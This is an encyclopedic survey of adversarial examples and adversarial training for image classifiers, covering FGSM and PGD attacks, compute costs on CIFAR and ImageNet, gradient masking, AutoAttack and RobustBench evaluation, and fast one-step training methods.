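# Scaling adversarial example generation for large training datasets, and its effect on robustness

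## Adversarial examples, attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. In one, a classifier correctly labels a picture of a panda, but labels it a gibbon after an attacker shifts every pixel by an amount too small to see. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, alters the training images in this way and teaches the model to classify the altered versions correctly. Because the alterations depend on the model's current weights, the training program must regenerate them each time it returns to an image, which can take up most of the computation on a large dataset.

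Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make an image classifier output a chosen wrong label, and found one for every sample they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data. When they mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training set of a small digit classifier, its test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained without them. Their search was too slow for anything bigger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the search with a single gradient computation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) then took adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*,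 where it gave robustness to one-step attacks. Most later work uses the form of adversarial training from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

### Perturbation budgets and datasets

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Papers usually divide these values by 255 so they run from 0 to 1. A perturbation, written δ, is a list of changes, one for each value in the image. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ, measured by a norm.

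The ℓ∞ norm measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single value in the image. A budget of 8/255, about 3.1% of the full scale, lets every value move independently by up to 8 levels, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. A budget of 4/255, about 1.6% of the scale, narrows that range to 116 to 124. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows either one of them to move by half its range or all of them to move by about 2.3 levels.

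Small changes to individual inputs can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of inputs, and a 224×224 colour image has 150,528.

Most of the evidence on fast adversarial training comes from four image collections.

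| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 32×32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 32×32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 64×64 |
| ImageNet-1K | about 1.28 million | 1,000 | varies, usually cropped to 224×224 |

One pass over ImageNet-1K at its usual crop size covers roughly 1,250 times as many pixels as one pass over CIFAR-10, so a method that is practical on CIFAR-10 may take too much compute on ImageNet-1K. Older papers also use MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale handwritten digits, which remain readable under much larger perturbation budgets (0.25 or 0.3).

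### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and S for the set of allowed perturbations. E is the average over the data. L is the loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label.

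The inner maximisation in the formula holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed perturbation of each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. A training program alternates between the two by attacking each image in a batch, updating the weights on the perturbed images, and moving on to the next batch.

Alternating between finding the worst perturbation δ and updating the weights might not work, since the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if the loss is smooth and the inner search finds a true maximum, the gradient computed there with δ held fixed gives a direction that lowers the whole objective. Real networks meet neither condition, because their loss has kinks and the search finds only an approximate maximum,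 but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The theorem does show why it is risky to limit the compute used for the inner search. If the search returns a poor δ, the weight update lowers the loss at the wrong point, and the worst case may not improve at all.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training a digit classifier on adversarial examples made it much more robust to them than training on random noise of the same maximum size. The undefended classifier misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on examples from their one-step attack reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training on random noise left it at 86.2% or above.

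### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues named their attack the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent with K steps, or PGD-K, takes smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each one:

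xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ), for t = 0, 1, …, K − 1

Π is the projection, which returns the point to the allowed range. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each pixel value to within ε of its original and to between 0 and 1. The search usually starts at x₀ = x + δ₀, where δ₀ is drawn at random from within the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which is enough to cross most of the allowed range from any starting point. Each step requires running the image through the network (a forward pass) and then computing gradients back through it (a backward pass).

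A classifier with two features can illustrate both attacks. It computes the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6 and answers "yes" when s is positive. The input (0.6, 0.5) has the true label "yes" and a score of 0.2, so the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + exp(−s)), which rises as the score falls, and ε = 0.1. The gradient of the loss at this input is (−1.35, 0.90), with signs (−1, +1). FGSM adds ε times these signs to the input, which gives (0.5, 0.6). The score is now −0.3, so the classifier answers incorrectly.

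PGD-4 with α = 0.04 and a random start at (0.65, 0.48) goes as follows.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.65, 0.48) | 0.39 |
| 1 | (0.61, 0.52) | (0.61, 0.52) | 0.19 |
| 2 | (0.57, 0.56) | (0.57, 0.56) | −0.01 |
| 3 | (0.53, 0.60) | (0.53, 0.60) | −0.21 |
| 4 | (0.49, 0.64) | (0.50, 0.60) | −0.30 |

PGD computes four gradients to reach the same point that FGSM reaches with one. Changing each feature by at most 0.1 can lower this score by at most 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, and both attacks lowered it by exactly that much, from 0.2 to −0.3. A linear classifier's gradient has the same signs everywhere, so the first gradient is enough to find the worst allowed change. On real data, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s.

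Adding 40(x₁ − 0.6)² makes the score nonlinear but doesn't change the score or its gradient at the original input, so FGSM still moves to (0.5, 0.6). The score there is now +0.1, and the classifier still answers correctly. Four PGD steps of 0.025 from the original input do find an adversarial example, at (0.55, 0.6), where the score is −0.05. The gradient in x₁ changes sign at x₁ = 0.5625, so PGD reverses direction in x₁ after passing that point, while FGSM overshoots because it uses only the gradient at the original input. PGD still misses the lowest score in the range, about −0.056, because its fixed steps of 0.025 jump back and forth across the minimum.

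How far FGSM falls short on a real network thus depends on how nonlinear the loss is within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. At large ε, networks they trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD, a failure discussed in a later section. PGD looked dependable because, from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images, it reached maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better ones.

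### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Strictly, robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still labels correctly. This estimate can be too high but not too low, since a better attack might have succeeded on some of those images.

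Measured robust accuracy can vary considerably with the attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. A robust accuracy figure therefore means very little without the attack and the budget.

The error can be far larger than ten points when a model has gradient masking, which makes its gradients misleading to attacks even though adversarial examples still exist. In the two-feature classifier, for example, multiplying the original linear score by 1,000 changes none of the answers, so (0.5, 0.6) is still an adversarial example. But the score at the original input is now 200, the classifier's confidence is almost 100%, and the gradient of the loss is so close to zero that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. FGSM and PGD started at that input therefore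 don't move, and an evaluator who relied on them would record the input as robust.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. The causes included operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. They used attacks adapted to each cause to break six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which was also among the nine, did not rely on masking and withstood their attacks.

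They also listed signs that gradient masking is likely: one-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, or a much larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than many papers have assumed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so their absence does not rule masking out. Masking is a direct risk for training methods that use little compute, because a model that trains against a weak attack can lower its loss by making that attack's gradients less useful.

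### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adapting an attack to every new defence takes expertise and time, and researchers testing their own defence have little reason to try hard to break it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to its usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when the model is very confident.

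AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls. One of these maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a ratio of differences between class scores, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

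For all but one of 49 published models, Croce and Hein measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model classified 89.48% of the test images correctly under the cross-entropy version of PGD alone, but none under the full ensemble of attacks.

AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up to compare models under identical conditions. The leaderboard uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. To keep the test reliable, it excludes models with zero gradients, randomness in their predictions, or an optimisation loop at prediction time. It has no Tiny-ImageNet track, so results on that dataset are best compared within a single paper.

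On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, an ordinary model scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. The entry for Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy. The top model, trained with 300 million added synthetic images, reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. CIFAR-100 is much harder, and the best RobustBench entry there has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

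Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 entry, which adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation. A lead of one or two percentage points under AutoAttack alone is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

Robustness also reduces clean accuracy, and papers on robust models rarely report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 RobustBench models and compares 184 of them with an ordinary model of the same or a closely related architecture. The other two are both in the first row of the table and are counted in every column except the last.

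| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |

The CIFAR-100 loss is the least certain of these because most of its comparisons use a related architecture. The loss falls to 13.96 points if we include only the ten models with exact matches.

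## What it costs to attack every training example

In ordinary training, each image takes one forward and one backward pass per weight update. Adversarial training with PGD-K adds K more of each before the update, because each attack step needs the gradient at the point where the previous step ended. PGD-K training therefore takes roughly K+1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this estimate. The attack steps on an image must also run one after another, so extra processors can attack more images at once but can't run the steps for any one image in parallel.

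Measured times roughly follow the rule. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained WideResNet-34-10, an image classifier with 46 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training took 3.88 hours and PGD-10 training took 45.22 hours, about 11.6 times as long. The rule gives 11. Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025) still cite these training times in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*. The table adds the other runs from Zhang and colleagues and three that Shafahi and colleagues timed on a similar network.

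| Source and dataset | K | Ordinary training (minutes) | PGD-K training (minutes) | Ratio | K+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 233 | 1,134 | 4.9 | 4 |
| | 5 | 233 | 1,574 | 6.8 | 6 |
| | 10 | 233 | 2,713 | 11.6 | 11 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 780 | 5,418 | 6.9 | 8 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 811 | 2,053 | 2.5 | 3 |
| | 7 | 811 | 5,157 | 6.4 | 8 |

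The rule is off by up to about 22% in either direction. In the runs of Zhang and colleagues, each step beyond the third added about 226 minutes, close to the 233 minutes of ordinary training, so the excess over K+1 is a fixed overhead. The ratios below K+1 probably occur because programs can skip the gradients with respect to the weights during attack steps, which need only the gradient with respect to the image. The weight gradients are about a third of the arithmetic in a full pass.

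### ImageNet-1K worked through

Ordinary training on ImageNet-1K for 90 epochs takes 1.28 million × 90 = 115 million forward-backward passes, one per image per epoch. PGD-K training multiplies this by K+1.

These counts can be converted to hours using a published run. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer classifier, using PGD-30 for 110 epochs. This took about 38 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs, or 4,864 GPU-hours. The last column of the table scales that figure to 90 epochs and to other values of K.

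| Training | Passes (millions) | Equivalent ordinary epochs | Share of passes spent on attacks | Estimated V100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 115 | 90 | 0% | 128 |
| PGD-1 | 230 | 180 | 50% | 257 |
| PGD-3 | 461 | 360 | 75% | 514 |
| PGD-10 | 1,267 | 990 | 91% | 1,412 |
| PGD-30 | 3,571 | 2,790 | 97% | 3,980 |

On a single V100, ordinary training would take a little over five days, and PGD-30 training would take about five and a half months. Every row has the same number of weight updates.

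### Early runs on ImageNet

The first groups to train against multi-step attacks on ImageNet needed clusters. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) describes a method that penalizes a model for giving different class scores to an image and its adversarial version. Training took about six days on 53 workers with one P100 GPU each. Fifty workers contributed gradients, three were backups, and 17 more machines stored the weights.

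Attacking every training example did not guarantee a robust model. Kannan and colleagues tested their models with targeted attacks, which try to make the model output a particular wrong class, at a budget of 16/255. Adversarial training reached 3.9% robust accuracy without the logit pairing penalty and 27.9% with it. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101 later reached 49.7% under a similar test, though its architecture and much of its training set-up were different. These tests used at most ten attack steps, which is too few for a reliable figure. Xie and colleagues' best model, a larger network with added layers for removing noise, had 55.7% robust accuracy after ten steps but 42.6% after 2,000.

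Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, also trained with PGD-30, but gave each image its own perturbation budget. This took 92 hours on 64 V100s for ResNet-50, and 78 and 94 hours on 128 V100s for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. The ResNet-101 run took twice as long as Xie and colleagues' run, partly because choosing each image's budget required extra ten-step attacks.

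Newer GPUs run the same passes much faster, but they also speed up ordinary training, so the ratio stays at K+1. The same ratio applies to far larger datasets, such as the web-scale collections used for AdvXL. A later section gives AdvXL's compute estimates.

### Why the examples can't be made once and stored

Attacking every training example is difficult because an attack fits each perturbation to the model's current weights, and every update changes those weights. Storage is manageable. At one byte per value, a perturbed copy of every ImageNet training image at 224×224 would take up about 193 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

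The two-feature classifier from the previous section shows the effect. Its score was 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6, and the worst allowed change took the input (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.6). Suppose training changes the score to 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.75. The stored example (0.5, 0.6) now scores 0.05, so the classifier gets it right. But the worst allowed change to the original input now leads to (0.5, 0.4), which scores −0.05, so the classifier gets it wrong. A program that kept training on the stored example would never train on this new one.

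Mądry and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack becomes when its examples are made against a different network's weights. Their robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 50.0% of PGD-7 examples made against its own weights and 64.2% of those made against a separately trained robust copy of the network. Its accuracy rose to 86.0% on examples made against a copy with ordinary training, almost as high as on clean images. Training a partly robust model on examples stored from an ordinary network would therefore improve its robustness very little.

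A model's weights change gradually, so an adversarial example stays useful for some number of updates. Between visits to the same image, a model is updated 391 times on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, and about 5,000 times on ImageNet with batches of 256. A later section covers methods that carry perturbations over from one visit to the next.

### Fewer passes don't always save time

The K+1 rule gives the number of passes, but the time each pass takes depends on how busy the GPU is. Each call to the attack has a fixed overhead for launching programs on the GPU, allocating memory and synchronising. If the network and the batch are small and the GPU is powerful, this overhead takes up most of the time. Zhan and colleagues measured how many batches of 128 images a machine could attack in about the time it needed for one. A machine with four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs could attack six batches with ResNet-18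 on 32×32 images and three with WideResNet-34-10. A machine with a single RTX 4090 could attack only one with either network.

The AttackRider method uses this idle capacity. It reads several batches, attacks all the images in one call, shuffles them, splits them back into batches of the original size and updates the weights once for each batch. Each image still goes through the same number of passes. With ten attack steps and six batches, the time should fall from 6 × 11 = 66 units to 10 + 6 = 16, a 4.1-fold speed-up. The measured speed-up on CIFAR-10 was 3.4-fold.

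The table gives results for ResNet-18 on the four-GPU machine. N-FGSM is a one-step method, and BulletTrain attacks only the images rated most useful, typically 20% to 40% of all images. Later sections describe both kinds of method.

| Base method and dataset | Minutes without AttackRider | Minutes with AttackRider | Speed-up | AutoAttack accuracy without | AutoAttack accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
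| PGD-10, CIFAR-10 | 162 | 47 | 3.42 | 46.72% | 46.77% |
| PGD-10, CIFAR-100 | 166 | 48 | 3.48 | 24.62% | 23.92% |
| PGD-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 340 | 228 | 1.49 | 16.15% | 15.90% |
| N-FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 36 | 24 | 1.50 | 43.60% | 43.29% |
| BulletTrain, CIFAR-10 | 173 | 58 | 2.98 | 45.58% | 45.01% |

BulletTrain without AttackRider took 173 minutes, compared with 162 for plain PGD-10 training, even though it attacked fewer than half of the images. Attacking a smaller batch saved no time because the GPU was already underused, and selecting the images added work.

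AttackRider also tests how stale an adversarial example can be. When six batches are packed into one attack, the last batch uses examples made against weights that are five updates old. For PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, this had no visible effect on robust accuracy. When BulletTrain packed about 14 batches into each attack, its AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.5 points, to 44.08%. Merging the packed batches into one large update cut PGD-10 training to 32 minutes but was much worse for robustness, with AutoAttack accuracy dropping to 42.58%. Speeding up training without this loss therefore depends on keeping the original number of updates.

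Zhan and colleagues don't aim the method at large models or large batches, which already keep a GPU busy. The gain shrank to 1.49 on the 64×64 images of Tiny-ImageNet and would probably be smaller still at ImageNet's usual 224×224. At that scale, the number of passes is a reasonable guide to training time.

### What an inexact attack gives up

The cheaper methods in the following sections mostly save passes by searching less thoroughly for the worst perturbation. If the search returns a perturbation δ̂, then

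L(θ, x + δ̂, y) = max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) − gap, where gap ≥ 0.

The loss computed during training is thus a lower bound on the worst-case loss. In the previous section's nonlinear example, the loss is 0.644 at the FGSM point and 0.718 after four PGD steps, while the true maximum is 0.722.

Training lowers the loss on the examples the attack finds. That loss can fall because the worst-case loss falls, which makes the model more robust, or because the gap between the two grows, which means the attack misses adversarial examples that still exist. The training loss alone can't show which has happened. When Mądry and colleagues trained their larger CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, the attack stopped working but the model gained no robustness. It classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images correctly, compared with 90.3% of clean ones, but its accuracy under PGD-7 was 0.0%.

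An inexact search also affects the direction of the weight update. Danskin's theorem, introduced in the previous section, justifies the update only at a true maximum, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) cautions that the update can be misleading if the search ends far below that maximum.

Mądry and colleagues offered a partial answer for PGD, which usually stops near a local maximum of the loss. If that point is the worst perturbation within some smaller region of the budget, the theorem applies to that region. The update then improves the model against perturbations there, though perturbations elsewhere in the budget may become more harmful.

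Even a true maximum is only sure to be enough when a single perturbation reaches it. Mądry and colleagues argued that the gradient there still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss when several perturbations tie. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample. A simpler case shows what goes wrong. Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations of an image give losses of

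A = 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂ and B = 1 − θ₁ + θ₂.

At θ = (0, 0) both losses are 1, so both perturbations are true maxima. If the attack returns the first perturbation, the gradient is (2, 1), and a step of 0.1 against it moves the weights to (−0.2, −0.1). Loss A falls to 0.5 but loss B rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.1. A smaller step in the same direction would still raise it. Lowering θ₂ alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9, but the gradient at one perturbation isn't enough to find that direction.

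Latorre and colleagues proposed an update that accounts for several maxima. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method uses a finite set of adversarial examples to approximate the direction of steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD training early in training. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, which are both very common, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory can't explain this. The theory therefore identifies real ways training can fail, but it is a poor guide to how often they occur or how many attack steps are enough.

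Training with fewer attack steps takes less time but lowers robust accuracy. In the WideResNet runs of Zhang and colleagues, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 39.18% after training with three steps, 43.85% with five and 47.04% with ten. Going from three steps to five gained 4.7 points for 440 extra minutes, and going from five to ten gained another 3.2 points for a further 1,139 minutes. On MNIST, with its much larger perturbation budget of 0.3, cutting steps lowered robust accuracy far more. Accuracy under PGD-40 was 96.56% after training with 40 steps, 77.00% with ten and 42.39% with five, although clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout.

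### Where savings can come from

The cost for each image in each epoch, in full passes, is about

1 + f · K · c,

where f is the share of images attacked, K is the number of steps and c is the cost of one step relative to a full pass. Standard PGD-10 training has f = 1 and c = 1, which gives 11.

The most direct way to reduce compute is to take fewer attack steps, and a single step brings the total down to 2 passes per image. Another is to reduce c, the compute per step, for example by running most steps through only the first layer of the network, as Zhang and colleagues do, or by having a trained generator output the perturbation. The attack can also share work with training. In free adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, one backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, so the attack needs no extra passes. Finally, attacking only 30%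 of the images, with ten steps each, takes an average of 4 passes per image instead of 11, plus the compute needed to choose the images.

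## Attacks of a single gradient step

Training against a one-step attack takes two passes per image, compared with 11 for PGD-10. The ImageNet model that Kurakin and colleagues trained this way in 2016 had almost no robustness to multi-step attacks. Researchers largely dismissed one-step training until *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that a few small changes make it work.

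### Mixed batches and random budgets

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, on 50 machines that each processed 32 images at a time. The program attacked 16 of the 32 images, left the other 16 clean, and computed the loss as

(sum of clean losses + 0.3 × sum of adversarial losses) / (16 + 0.3 × 16).

Attacked images made up half of each batch of 32 but only 23% of the weight in the loss. Mixing clean and attacked images was important because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal values using statistics from the whole batch. It also reduced computation to an average of 1.5 passes per image. Attacking all 32 images lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3% and raised accuracy at the largest attack budget by only 0.4 points.

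Models trained with a single fixed ε became robust only to that ε. Kurakin and colleagues therefore drew a separate ε for each image from a normal distribution centred on zero, keeping only values between 0 and 16 (out of 255). About 72% of the images got an ε below 8.

Their attack was a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class the model considers least likely, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)).

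The table shows the share of test images classified correctly. The iterative attacks took up to 20 steps of 1/255.

| Test attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
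| | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, true label | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training nearly closed the accuracy gap between clean and attacked images under the one-step attack. It barely helped against the first iterative attack and slightly reduced accuracy against the second. Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples and saw no benefit.

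In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that adversarial training had weakened the attack instead of strengthening the model. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss an iterative attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained model misclassified 26.6% of the one-step examples made against its own weights, but 36.3% of those made against an undefended Inception v4. An attacker who knows a model's weights should do better than one who doesn't, so this result points to gradient masking.

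### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues both trained and tested with ordinary FGSM, their model was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It correctly classified 88.7% of images attacked at 8/255, compared with 76.6% of clean images. They attributed this to label leaking, in which the perturbation can reveal the true label because FGSM uses that label to compute it.

For the linear two-feature classifier from the first section, for example, FGSM with ε = 0.1 adds (−0.1, +0.1) to every input labelled "yes" and (+0.1, −0.1) to every input labelled "no". A model that can detect which pattern was added can give the right answer without using the original input. Perturbations of ImageNet photographs vary much more, but Kurakin and colleagues believed that a single gradient step was still predictable enough for a network to recognise. The effect disappeared with iterative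 attacks, whose output is more varied.

To remedy this, they computed the perturbation without the true label. For testing, they recommended using the class the model predicts. This worked badly for training, giving 40.9% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, compared with 37.9% for a model with no adversarial training. Training on images moved towards the least likely class gave 76.2%, and using a random class gave 76.5%. When they trained and tested with the least likely class, accuracy on attacked images stayed below clean accuracy, as it should.

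Most later one-step methods went back to using the true label, and researchers tested them with multi-step attacks instead. Label leaking is still a concern, and *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* connects it to the training collapse covered in the next section.

### A random start and a larger step

Tramèr and colleagues had already added a random step to FGSM, but only a restricted one that moved every value by the same amount, up or down. Wong and colleagues let the attack start anywhere within the budget. For each image, their training program does the following:

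1. Draw δ at random, with each value uniform between −ε and ε.
2. Add α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)) to δ, with α = 1.25ε.
3. Clip every value of δ to between −ε and ε.
4. Update the weights on x + δ.

The table shows how much each choice mattered on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is under PGD-50 with ten random restarts.

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
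| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image, with early stopping | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random, with early stopping | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% |

The zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which a partly robust model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. With early stopping, the program runs PGD-5 on one batch of training images after each epoch and ends training if accuracy under this attack has suddenly dropped. This preserves some robustness, but the model stops learning too soon and has poor clean accuracy.

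To check for the gradient masking seen in the earlier failures, Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks and computed their exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Exact computation wasn't feasible for the larger networks, so the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results rely on PGD attacks.

One explanation for why the random start helps is that it exposes the model to perturbations throughout the allowed range, while plain FGSM produces only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by forcing every PGD-10 training example into a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10, so the model did not need perturbations from inside the range. They argued that the random start helps by making the final perturbation shorter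 on average. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy with early stopping, almost the same as the 45.60% they measured with a random start.

### What the attack saved and what the schedule saved

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, which took 80 hours with the original PGD code. Most of the speed-up came from two techniques borrowed from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training, rather than from the attack. The first was a cyclic learning rate, which makes the weight updates grow over the first half of training and shrink over the second, so the model needs far fewer epochs. The second was doing much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers.

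| Training to about 45% robust accuracy | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| PGD-7, fast training techniques | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| One step with random start, fast training techniques | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

The fast training techniques, together with a change of network, made PGD-7 training 284 times faster. Switching to the one-step attack sped up training by only a further factor of 2.8. Each epoch took about a quarter of the time, as the K+1 rule predicts, but the one-step method needed 15 epochs instead of 10.

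PGD-7 also did better than one-step training when Wong and colleagues trained both for longer. With the fast techniques, PGD-7 reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, while the best one-step model reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. Their claim that one-step training is as effective as PGD training therefore holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but not against PGD training with the same fast techniques.

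*Fast is better than free* trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 15 epochs in 12.1 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. With perturbations of up to 2/255, clean accuracy was 60.9% and robust accuracy was 43.4%. At 4/255, they were 55.5% and 30.2%. Free adversarial training, covered in a later section, took 52.2 hours, or 38.8 with 16-bit arithmetic. Its robust accuracy was almost the same (43.3% and 31.1%), and its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points higher.

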